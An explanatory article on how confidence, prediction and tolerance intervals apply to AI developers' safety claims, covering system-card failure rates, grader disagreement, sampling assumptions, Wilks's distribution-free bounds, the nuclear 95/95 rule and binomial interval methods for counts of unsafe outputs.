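# Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals in AI safety reports: what a developer can say about the share of safe outputs

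## What does "99.9% of outputs are safe" refer to?

Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals are ranges that statisticians compute from a sample to describe the larger collection it came from. A confidence interval estimates one unknown number, such as an average. A tolerance interval gives limits that contain at least a stated share of the collection. Both are relevant to how companies report the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Much of that report gives percentages of test prompts that the model answered harmlessly, often with a margin of error.

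Whether "99.9% of outputs are safe" supports any promise about the model's next answer, as readers may assume it does, depends on what it is a percentage of. An output here is one response or one completed sequence of actions, judged safe or unsafe as a unit. The failure rate is the share of outputs that are unsafe, so "99.9% of outputs are safe" means the same as "the failure rate is 0.1%". The failure rate is often easier to work with because 99.9% and 99.5% look alike, yet a model at 99.5% fails five times as often.

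### The parts of the percentage

Nobody can check the claim until it names the prompts, the system, the grader and the period.

Developers often pick difficult prompts on purpose. OpenAI built the prompt set for the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models handled less than ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Using a different set of prompts can raise or lower the share of safe outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a family of voice models, has separate tables for prompts that came from users and prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies. GPT-Live-1 responded safely to 90% of the users' prompts about mental health and 84% of the generated ones. For emotional reliance, which concerns a user's growing dependence on the model, it responded safely to 82%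 of the users' prompts and 91% of the generated ones.

The description of the prompts should also include the length of the exchange. In the child-safety tests of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful requests. But it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several turns. Describing the model only as "99.9% safe on child safety" would hide this difference.

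The claim also needs to specify the system tested, because developers seldom release a language model on its own. They usually add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They often also add filters, which are separate programs that check requests or responses and can block them. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once with no system prompt and once with the near-final system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai. The harmless response rate was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it. The system prompt alone therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about eleven, from 5.33% to 0.47%. Both figures leave out the real-time probes and later monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so neither describes exactly what customers encounter.

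Even a product name may not make clear which system a figure describes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

A person or, often, another language model grades each output as safe or unsafe, using the developer's own written criteria. OpenAI counts an output as safe if its policies do not disallow it. Anthropic calls its grading of single requests deliberately conservative. Many of the Fable 5.1 responses that it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have reported a higher percentage of safe outputs for the same responses.

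Graders also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same responses to two sets of requests. The first set had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 requests involving violence and similar harms. The graders' safety verdicts were fairly close on the second set. On the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, so its verdicts differed from those of the other five. Translation also changed some verdicts. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the responses into five more languages, Haiku's safety verdicts on the first set matched across languages only about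 80% of the time. GPT-4o-Mini's matched every time, but that doesn't show they were correct, and GPT-4o-Mini had also written the responses.

The measured failure rate depends on the grader. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before they answer, three automated graders flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same outputs. They also partly disagreed about which outputs to flag. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was below 0.5 for two of the three pairs of graders. Averaged over many outputs, the trends were still broadly the same under each grader, so a comparison between two models may hold under a different grader even if the percentages change.

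Finally, the figure refers to a particular period, because developers keep changing their systems after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. The purpose was to stop blocking legitimate questions, and work such as virology stayed off limits, so the failure rate may have barely changed. A measurement made with the launch filters cannot show whether it did, because Anthropic has since replaced them. Measurement methods change too. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

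### Population, sample and failure rate

A claim that names all four parts has a defined population, the full set of outputs or prompts that the claim is about. For a failure rate, the population is every output that the named system would give to prompts from the named pool during the named period, with the named grader's verdict on each. Nobody can inspect all of it. The pool may hold millions of prompts, and a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a safe output one time and an unsafe one the next. The developer therefore tests a sample, a limited number of outputs, and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest.

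Random sampling justifies generalizing from the test to the whole pool of prompts. In its simplest form, every prompt in the pool has the same chance of entering the test. The sampling then doesn't favor easy or hard prompts, and the developer can use probability theory to estimate how far the sample's results are likely to differ from the pool's. Even a large test set doesn't support such an estimate for ordinary traffic if staff assembled it by hand or chose the prompts for difficulty.

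Many published tests use questions that nobody sampled from a larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen "super-population" of similar questions. This assumption allows the statistics of random sampling to be applied, but the super-population may not resemble the prompts that real users send.

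Miller writes the score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ. If an unsafe output scores 1 and a safe one 0, then *x*ᵢ is the chance that prompt *i* yields an unsafe output, and *ε*ᵢ is the random difference between that chance and the score of the model's single answer. The failure rate is the average of the *x*ᵢ over the whole population. It is a fixed number that the developer does not know. The developer estimates it from the share of unsafe outputs in the sample, which varies from test to test.

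The variation has two sources, which Miller separates in a formula. With *n* independently drawn prompts and one answer to each, the variance of the estimate (its average squared distance from the true value) is (Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*. Var(*x*) comes from the choice of prompts, some of which are riskier than others, and E[*σ*²] comes from the randomness of the answers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the published scores of two separate models do.

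Whether the choice of questions adds uncertainty depends on the population the developer has in mind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty about performance on the fixed set, because that set includes every question of interest. It does add uncertainty about performance across the wider universe, so the margin of error should be larger. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe.

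Dividing by *n* is valid only if the prompts are independent, meaning that, for a given population, drawing one prompt and judging its output doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Tests often break this condition. One arithmetic test that Miller examined has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Accounting for this raised the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. For a reading test with several questions on each passage, the same correction tripled the standard error. Repeated answers to one prompt are related in the same way. Anthropic's test of influence operations for Fable 5.1 uses sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. If the ten conversations from each scenario always turned out alike, all 160 would provide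 only as much information as sixteen.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has a defined pool of prompts, such as a month of logged requests or a library that a policy team wrote. The pool is so large that removing a few thousand prompts hardly changes it. The developer draws 10,000 prompts at random, gives each one once to a fixed version of the system, and has a fixed grader mark the outputs. The grader marks 8 of them unsafe, so the observed failure rate is 8 / 10,000 = 0.08% and the observed share of safe outputs is 99.92%.

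Finding 8 failures in 10,000 outputs does not prove that more than 99.9% of outputs are safe, because 8 is the result of one sample. Luko and Brown (2024) point out that further samples of the same size, drawn under the same conditions, would each give a different estimate. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the expected number of failures would be 10, but the developer would see 8 or fewer in about one test out of three. If the true rate were 0.05%, the expected number would be 5, but the developer would still see 8 or more in about 13% of tests. The result is therefore unsurprising under either rate, although one is twice the other. The developer would need to test more prompts to tell the two rates apart, because checking the same 10,000 outputs more carefully would not help.

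Someone who has to act on these data can ask at least three questions, each of which needs a different kind of interval. Hahn and Meeker (1991), in *Statistical Intervals*, a guide for practitioners, cover the three separately, in manufacturing terms: the true proportion of "nonconforming" items, limits that contain a specified percentage of a population, and the number of nonconforming items in a future sample.

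The claim may refer to the average failure rate, an unknown fixed number that the 0.08% estimates. The developer can report a confidence interval for this rate, which is a range computed from the sample and intended to contain it. A regulator needs this interval to compare two systems or to know how many unsafe outputs to expect in the long run.

A developer may want to know what limit nearly all outputs stay within. That depends on how much individual outputs vary, which is hard to tell from an average. The online explainer *You might want a tolerance interval* gives the example of a car journey with a reported time of 44 ± 9 minutes, where the ± 9 is a 95% confidence interval. The average journey probably takes between 35 and 53 minutes, but tomorrow's journey can easily fall outside that range because journeys vary. A driver who wants limits on most journeys needs a tolerance interval.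 To find such a limit for a language model, the developer needs a measure that comes in degrees, such as a severity score from 0 to 10 for how harmful each output is. The developer could then look for a score that at least 99.9% of outputs do not exceed. The grader in the running example recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", so the limit could take only two values.

Suppose a developer wants to predict how many failures the system will produce on another 10,000 prompts from the same pool. The natural guess is 8, the same as in the first sample. Even if the true failure rate were exactly 0.08%, the new batch would have between 5 and 11 failures only about 79% of the time, and the developer does not know the true rate. A prediction interval, which is a range computed to contain a specified future result, therefore has to allow for chance variation in both the first sample and the new batch.

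## How do confidence, tolerance and prediction intervals differ?

If a grader scores the severity of every output, here from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful), a developer can use one test to compute a confidence interval for the average score, a prediction interval for the next score, and a tolerance interval for a stated share of all scores.

People often use a confidence interval where they need a prediction or tolerance interval. *You might want a tolerance interval* cites "What about the Other Intervals?", a 1992 article in which the statistician Stephen Vardeman lamented the neglect of these two. His example is a mileage test on several cars of one model. A manufacturer projecting the fuel consumption of its whole fleet can use a confidence interval for the mean mileage. Someone renting one car who wonders whether a full tank will last 350 miles needs a prediction interval. An engineer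 who must make the tank big enough for 99% of the cars to travel 400 miles needs a tolerance interval.

### The definitions

Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be the severity scores of *n* outputs drawn independently from the population, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of the population that scores *x* or lower. From the *n* scores the developer computes a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. The confidence level is 1 − *α*, so *α* = 0.05 corresponds to 95%. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2009), in *Statistical Tolerance Regions*, the standard monograph on the subject, distinguish the intervals by what the limits have to contain:

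- A confidence interval for a fixed unknown number *θ*, such as the mean score, satisfies P(*L* ≤ *θ* ≤ *U*) = 1 − *α*.
- A prediction interval for the next score satisfies P(*L* ≤ *X*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *U*) = 1 − *α*.
- A tolerance interval with content *p* satisfies P(*F*(*U*) − *F*(*L*) ≥ *p*) = 1 − *α*.

For harm, only the upper limit usually matters, because an unusually harmless output is not a problem. The third condition then becomes P(*F*(*U*) ≥ *p*) = 1 − *α*, and *U* is an upper tolerance bound. Some methods cannot achieve the confidence level exactly, so Weisstein's *Tolerance Interval* uses "at least 1 − *α*" instead of equality.

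The probabilities in the first and third conditions refer only to the sample, because the mean score and the function *F* are fixed while *L* and *U* change from one test to the next. In the second condition the next output is random too, which makes prediction intervals easy to misread. *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution* (Proschan, 1952) discusses a 50% interval for the mean of a second sample. If someone repeatedly draws a first sample and then a second, the interval contains the second sample's mean for half of the pairs. The share can be different for one particular first sample, and an unlucky one can give an interval that misses the means of most possible second samples.

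A developer that tests a model once and then serves millions of outputs is in this position, because it keeps using the same bound. In Proschan's example of a battery factory, a sample of thirty batteries has a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90. The limits that contain 95% of all the batteries on average, over repeated samples, are 5.65 and 9.39 volts. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the limits from this one sample contain at least 95% of the batteries has to widen them to about 5.2 and 9.8 volts.

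The terms overlap. Proschan calls both pairs of limits tolerance intervals. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew call the first kind a "*β*-expectation tolerance interval", which they note is a prediction interval for one future observation. Here, "tolerance interval" always means the kind with a separate confidence level.

### Content and confidence

A tolerance statement contains two percentages, as in "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of outputs score 57 or lower". The 99%, called the content, is a share of outputs. The 95% describes the method. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh random prompts, about 95% of the resulting bounds would have at least 99% of outputs at or below them. The other 5% would be too low because those samples happened to contain too few harmful outputs.

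A complete tolerance statement must give both the content and the confidence. Raising the content from 99% to 99.9% reduces the share of outputs that may exceed the bound. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% does not change that share, but it reduces the risk that the bound is wrong.

### A tolerance bound as a confidence bound on a quantile

An upper tolerance bound is also a confidence bound, though not on the mean. Define the quantile *q*ₚ as the lowest score *x* for which *F*(*x*) is at least *p*. With *p* = 0.99, it is the lowest score that at least 99% of outputs do not exceed. Whatever value *U* takes, *F*(*U*) ≥ *p* if and only if *U* ≥ *q*ₚ. The two events are the same, so they have the same probability:

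P(*F*(*U*) ≥ *p*) = P(*U* ≥ *q*ₚ) = 1 − *α*.

An upper tolerance bound with content *p* is also an upper confidence bound on the quantile *q*ₚ, so a developer can describe the same number either way. Readers who see "95% upper confidence bound" still need to know which quantity it bounds, because a bound on the mean score and a bound on the 99% quantile can be far apart. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew warn that the equivalence does not extend to ordinary two-sided tolerance intervals. These may leave out different shares of the population at the two ends, so a developer cannot compute them as confidence limits for two fixed quantiles.

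The equivalence also lets a developer check outputs against a threshold. In industrial hygiene, Krishnamoorthy and Mathew compare an upper tolerance bound on workers' exposure to a contaminant with the legal exposure limit. A developer that regards scores above 60 as unacceptable could do the same. If its upper tolerance bound for 99% of outputs is 60 or lower, it can state, at the bound's confidence level, that at most 1% of outputs score above 60. Once the threshold is fixed, the developer could also classify each output as acceptable or not and estimate the failure rate directly.

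### The largest score as a bound

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who originated statistical quality control, wanted to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. In response, the statistician Samuel Wilks developed the theory of tolerance intervals in 1941. Mosteller's encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S.* explains that Wilks took the word "tolerance" from industry, where it means the permitted variation in a part. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008) describes Wilks's limits as confidence limits for the location of a stated fraction of the population, which is the equivalence above.

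Wilks gave one solution for normally distributed measurements and another that works for any continuous distribution. The second uses only the order of the sample values. For an upper bound, the developer can take the largest of the *n* scores, and the confidence level follows in a few steps:

1. The largest score is too low a bound only if it lies below *q*ₚ.
2. For that to happen, all *n* scores must lie below *q*ₚ.
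3. One randomly drawn output scores below *q*ₚ with probability *p*.
4. The draws are independent, so all *n* scores lie below *q*ₚ with probability *p*ⁿ.

The largest score is therefore an upper tolerance bound for content *p* with confidence 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 58 outputs and 95% content, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁸ = 94.9%. With 59 outputs it is 95.2%, so 59 is the smallest sample size that gives 95% content at 95% confidence.

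Severity scores are not continuous, because graders usually give whole numbers and many outputs may share a score of 0. The argument still holds, because ties can make the probability in the third step smaller than *p* but never larger. The confidence is therefore at least 1 − *p*ⁿ. But the claim must be about outputs that score at or below the bound, not strictly below it.

Solving 1 − *p*ⁿ ≥ 1 − *α* for the sample size gives *n* ≥ ln *α* / ln *p*. The required samples are:

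| Content | Outputs needed for 95% confidence | Outputs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more outputs. But adding a 9 to the content, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many, because the sample has to be large enough to be likely to include at least one of the rare outputs above the quantile.

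Suppose the test outputs and the next output are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. The next score is then equally likely to hold any rank among all *n* + 1, so it exceeds the largest of the *n* test scores with probability at most 1 / (*n* + 1), or 5% when *n* = 19. Nineteen test outputs are therefore enough for a 95% prediction bound on one new output, while the tolerance bound needs 59. Conformal prediction, a method for setting filters, uses the same argument about ranks. But in up to 38% of tests with 19 outputs (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38), more than 5% of the population would score above the largest test score.

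A prediction interval can also cover several future observations together. A column by the standards organization ASTM gives an example in which the upper bound for the next five measurements is 22.85, with 95% confidence. Such bounds become harder to achieve as the future batch grows. Suppose a developer scores 10,000 outputs and wants the largest score to bound all of the next 10,000. The highest score among all 20,000 is as likely to fall in the second batch as in the first, so the chance of success is 50% if there are no ties. The developer would have to test 190,000 outputs to raise it to 95%. Yet the largest of the original 10,000 scores is a tolerance bound for 99.97% of the population at 95% confidence. The two results are consistent because this tolerance bound allows 0.03% of the population to score higher, which is an average of three outputs in a batch of 10,000.

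### Lower-ranked scores

The largest score is often an awkward bound because a single unusual output or grading mistake can determine it. With a bigger sample, the developer can use a score further down the ranking. Kirkpatrick (1977) defines the upper tolerance limit in general as the *m*th-largest value in the sample.

The *m*th-largest score is too low only if fewer than *m* of the *n* scores reach *q*ₚ. With a continuous distribution, each score reaches it with probability 1 − *p*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The confidence level is

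1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *p*)ʲ *p*ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where *j* runs from 0 to *m* − 1 and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* scores out of *n*. For *m* = 1 this reduces to Wilks's 1 − *p*ⁿ. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, used an equivalent formula, 1 − *I*ₚ(*n* − *m* + 1, *m*), where *I* is the incomplete beta function. Murphy published graphs of the solutions for samples of up to 500, which spared readers the computation.

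With 10,000 scores and a content of 99.9%, an average of 10 scores will reach the 99.9% quantile. The probability that fewer than five do is about 3%, so the fifth-largest score bounds at least 99.9% of outputs with 97% confidence. The sixth-largest gives only 93% confidence, so a developer who needs 95% should use the fifth-largest.

The tenth-largest score is a reasonable estimate of the quantile, since 10 is 0.1% of 10,000, but as a bound it has a confidence level of only 54%. To allow for sampling variation, the developer must use the fifth-largest score instead. It should also fix the rank before looking at the scores, because choosing whichever rank gives an attractive bound would invalidate the confidence level.

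Suppose the six highest scores are 91, 84, 77, 71, 66 and 64. The developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of outputs in the population score 66 or lower. It has learned much less about the other 0.1%. The statement would still be true if 1,000 in every million outputs scored above 66, and it puts no limit on how harmful those outputs are.

Two-sided intervals need more data than one-sided intervals because they leave out part of the population at each end. In Mosteller's example, the range from the smallest to the largest of 10 values contains at least 80% of the population with probability 0.62. If only an upper limit is needed, at least 80% of the population lies at or below the largest value with probability 0.89. Luko and Brown compare prediction and tolerance intervals for a sample of 22. The range from smallest to largest has 91% confidence as a prediction interval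 for one new value, but only 66% confidence as a tolerance interval for at least 90% of the population. Reaching 95% confidence would take 39 observations for the prediction interval and 46 for the tolerance interval.

Abraham Wald published a paper on tolerance limits for large samples in 1942, and in 1943 he extended Wilks's method to several measurements per item (both papers are cited in Wilks's *Order statistics*, 1948). With this extension, a developer could in principle bound severity and, say, the length of a harmful answer together. Hahn and Meeker later gave practitioners separate chapters on normal, distribution-free and pass-or-fail data, with a short guide to choosing an interval. Even so, Krishnamoorthy and Mathew quoted a 1991 plea that tolerance intervals "should be more widely understood and used".

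### Mean plus *k* standard deviations

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a developer can get a bound from a much smaller sample. The upper tolerance bound is *x̄* + *ks*, where *x̄* is the sample mean, *s* is the sample standard deviation, and the tolerance factor *k* depends on the sample size, the content and the confidence level.

With a known population mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the quantile would be *μ* + *zσ*, where *z* is 2.33 for 99% content. In practice the developer knows only *x̄* and *s*, either of which may be too low, so *k* has to be larger than *z*. The requirement *x̄* + *ks* ≥ *μ* + *zσ* can be rearranged as *T* ≤ *k*√*n*, with

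*T* = [√*n*(*μ* − *x̄*)/*σ* + *z*√*n*] / (*s*/*σ*).

*T* has a noncentral *t* distribution that does not depend on *μ* or *σ*, so the developer can look up its 95th percentile and divide by √*n* to find *k* for 95% confidence.

Two-sided limits are harder to compute. *Tolerance Limits for a Normal Distribution* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1946) gives a good approximation, *x̄* ± *urs*, where *r* allows for error in the sample mean and *u* allows for the chance that the sample standard deviation, *s*, is too small.

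For 100 scores, 99% content and 95% confidence, the one-sided tolerance factor is *k* = 2.68. The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends only 0.198 standard deviations on either side of *x̄*. If the mean score is 30 and the standard deviation is 10, the confidence interval runs from 28 to 32, while the tolerance bound is about 57. The confidence interval, 30 ± 2, describes only the average score, just as "44 ± 9 minutes" describes only the average car journey.

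A larger sample affects the intervals differently. The following distances are in sample standard deviations above the sample mean:

| Outputs scored | Upper limit of 95% confidence interval for the mean | 99% prediction bound for the next score | Tolerance bound, 99% content and 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.96 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.38 | 2.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
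| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| As the number grows without limit | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

As a developer tests more outputs, the confidence interval shrinks toward the true mean, because its width comes only from sampling uncertainty. The tolerance bound settles at the 99% quantile of the population. More testing gives a more precise estimate of that quantile but does not reduce the variation among the model's outputs. Only a change to the system, or to the prompts it receives, could lower the quantile.

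The distribution-free bound behaves the same way. With 10,000 scores, a developer seeking 99.9% content at 95% confidence must use the fifth-largest score, which has only 0.04% of the sample above it. With a million scores, it could use roughly the 950th-largest, which has about 0.095% above it. The allowance for luck has almost disappeared, so the bound lies very close to the 99.9% quantile.

### Skewed scores

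The formula that assumes a normal distribution is risky for harm severity scores, which are unlikely to follow one. If a model refuses or answers harmlessly nearly every time, most scores will be at or near 0 and a few may be very high. The mean and standard deviation are then a poor guide to scores at the upper end of the scale.

Suppose 98% of outputs score 0 and 2% score 90, so the true 99% quantile is 90. A typical sample of 100 outputs contains two scores of 90, which gives a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 12.7. The normal formula then gives a tolerance bound of about 36. The developer would report with "95% confidence" that at least 99% of outputs score 36 or lower, although 2% of them score 90. The formula gives a bound of 90 or more only if the sample contains at least 13 high scores. The probability of that, which is the actual confidence level, is less than one in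 a million.

A bigger sample would not fix this, because the normal bound would settle at about 31. The distribution-free method would need 299 outputs, and the largest score among them would be 90 in more than 99% of tests. Luko and Brown suggest nonparametric methods, which do not assume a particular distribution, when the data are not normally distributed.

Transforming skewed data sometimes makes the normal method usable. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew analyze measurements of lead in the air from 15 areas of a laboratory. The raw levels were skewed, but their logarithms fitted a normal distribution well, so one could apply the normal method to the logarithms and convert the resulting limit back to a lead level. This approach would probably fail for severity scores, because zero has no logarithm and no transformation can turn a large cluster of identical scores into a bell curve. A developer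 with enough outputs has little reason to risk relying on a transformation.

### The 59-run rule in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers already use Wilks's method in decisions about safety. They cannot stage reactor accidents, so they simulate them with computer codes. Older analyses used deliberately pessimistic assumptions throughout. Since the late 1980s, US regulators have also accepted realistic simulations with an analysis of their uncertainty, an approach called "best estimate plus uncertainty".

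In a typical analysis, engineers assign probability distributions to the uncertain inputs, draw a random set of inputs for each run, and record a result such as the fuel's peak temperature. After 59 runs, the highest recorded peak is an upper tolerance bound with 95% content and 95% confidence. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes this "95/95" calculation as common in the industry. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) uses a tolerance interval for a percentile as the test statistic in a safety decision.

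*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with established regulation. Analysts know how many runs they need before they start, and that number doesn't depend on how many uncertain inputs there are. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, proposed such an analysis for the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor that was to switch to a less enriched fuel.

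However, the bound is often much too high. Hallee and Metzroth tried the 59-run method on a case with a known 95th percentile of 1.645 and obtained 2.313, an overestimate of about 41%. The largest of 59 values lies, on average, above 98.3% of the population, although the analyst asked for only 95%. More runs reduce the excess by letting the analyst use a lower-ranked value. The second-largest of 93 values and the third-largest of 124 both satisfy the 95/95 requirement, and on average they lie above 97.9% and 97.6% of the population. Kirkpatrick's tables give sample sizes that keep the share of the population covered close to its target as well as above a minimum.

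The precedent is useful for AI developers because it shows that regulators can work with a statement that has both a content and a confidence level. But the 95% content is far too low to copy, since it would allow one output in twenty to exceed the bound. The population in the nuclear calculation is also limited to the runs that the code would produce with inputs from the assumed distributions. If the code misrepresents the reactor, or the engineers chose the wrong distributions, the 59 runs will not reveal the error, and adding more runs will not help.

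## What can be claimed when a grader marks each output safe or unsafe?

In most safety tests, the grader marks each output safe or unsafe without scoring its severity, and the developer counts the unsafe ones. Once the boundary between safe and unsafe is fixed, a tolerance bound on severity and a confidence bound on the failure rate support the same claim, so the developer needs only the confidence bound. In the running example, 8 unsafe outputs in 10,000 support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.85% of outputs are safe, but not the claim that at least 99.9% are.

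### Why the two bounds agree

Suppose the grader in the running example had scored severity from 0 to 100, and the developer had decided beforehand to count scores of 60 or lower as safe. The nine highest scores are 91, 84, 77, 71, 66, 64, 63, 61 and 58, so eight outputs are unsafe.

The developer uses the fifth-largest score as a tolerance bound, with 97% confidence that at least 99.9% of outputs score at or below it. If that score were 60 or lower, the developer could claim with the same confidence that at least 99.9% of outputs are safe. The score is 66, so the developer cannot make that claim.

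With a confidence bound, the developer ignores the scores and uses only the number of unsafe outputs, *K*. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value *r*ᵤ at which *K* or fewer failures would occur in only 5% of tests:

P(*K* or fewer failures in *n* outputs, if the failure rate is *r*ᵤ) = 0.05.

The two methods give the same verdict on 99.9%, for the following reasons:

1. The fifth-largest score is 60 or lower exactly when at most 4 of the 10,000 outputs score above 60.
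2. Low counts become less likely as the failure rate rises. The upper bound is therefore 0.1% or lower exactly when a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would produce *K* or fewer failures in at most 5% of tests.
3. Such a model produces 4 or fewer failures in 2.9% of tests and 5 or fewer in 6.7%.
4. The upper bound is therefore 0.1% or lower exactly when *K* is at most 4, which is the condition in step 1.

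The argument works for any sample size, content and confidence level, because the same binomial probability determines both the rank of the score and the largest acceptable count. For 10,000 outputs it gives:

| Unsafe outputs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Share of safe outputs supported at 95% confidence | Confidence in "at least 99.9% safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
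| 1 | 0.047% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 0.092% | 99.90% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.105% | 99.89% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.144% | 99.85% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.170% | 99.83% | 42% |

The observed share of safe outputs, 99.92%, is above 99.9%, but the developer can claim with only 67% confidence that the true share is too. More data could support the claim. If the developer tested 100,000 outputs and found 80 unsafe, the observed unsafe share would still be 0.08%, but the upper bound on the true unsafe share would fall to 0.096%, which is below the 0.1% limit that the claim requires.

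The developer has to choose the boundary before looking at the results, just as with the rank of the score. In the example, moving the boundary from 60 to 66 after the test would turn four of the eight failures into safe outputs and make the 99.9% claim appear to hold, but the 95% confidence level would no longer apply. Rewriting the grader's instructions after reading the flagged outputs causes the same problem, unless the developer then draws a new sample.

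### Three intervals for a failure rate

The upper bound in the table comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the failure rate at which *K* or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which *K* or more would. For 8 failures in 10,000 outputs, the interval runs from 0.035% to 0.158%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is lower, at 0.144%, because it allocates the whole 5% risk of error to the upper side. A claim that at least a given share of outputs is safe needs only the one-sided bound.

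The error bar in most published evaluations comes instead from a normal approximation. If *r̂* is the observed failure rate, the interval is

*r̂* ± *z*√(*r̂*(1 − *r̂*)/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The weak point is the square root, which should contain the true failure rate but contains the observed one. A sample that happens to have few failures therefore gives an estimate that is too low and an error bar that is too short.

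Wilson's method keeps the normal approximation but leaves the true rate in the square root. The interval consists of every rate *r* for which the observed rate lies within *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) of *r*. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[*r̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r̂*(1 − *r̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 10,000 outputs the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% interval, 8 failures | One-sided 95% upper bound, 8 failures | One-sided 95% upper bound, no failures |
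|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.025% to 0.135% | 0.127% | 0% |
| Wilson | 0.041% to 0.158% | 0.142% | 0.027% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.035% to 0.158% | 0.144% | 0.030% |

With 5 failures, the normal approximation would give an upper bound of 0.087% on the failure rate and wrongly support the claim that 99.9% of outputs are safe. Wilson's upper bound would be 0.103%, which is above the 0.1% failure rate that the claim allows.

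All three methods assume that the developer drew the prompts independently and took one output from each. Several outputs per prompt need different treatment.

### The error bar that shrinks to nothing

The normal approximation fails when every output is marked safe. *r̂* is then 0, so the square root is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model never fails. A developer would report 100% ± 0 whether it had tested three prompts or three million.

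Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true score. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) A real model's true score is unknown, so they simulated tests. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 1. For each score, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then computed several kinds of interval for each data set and repeated the experiment five times.

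The 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, also contained it too rarely. Wilson's intervals contained it about as often as stated, even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer them to Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider wider than necessary.

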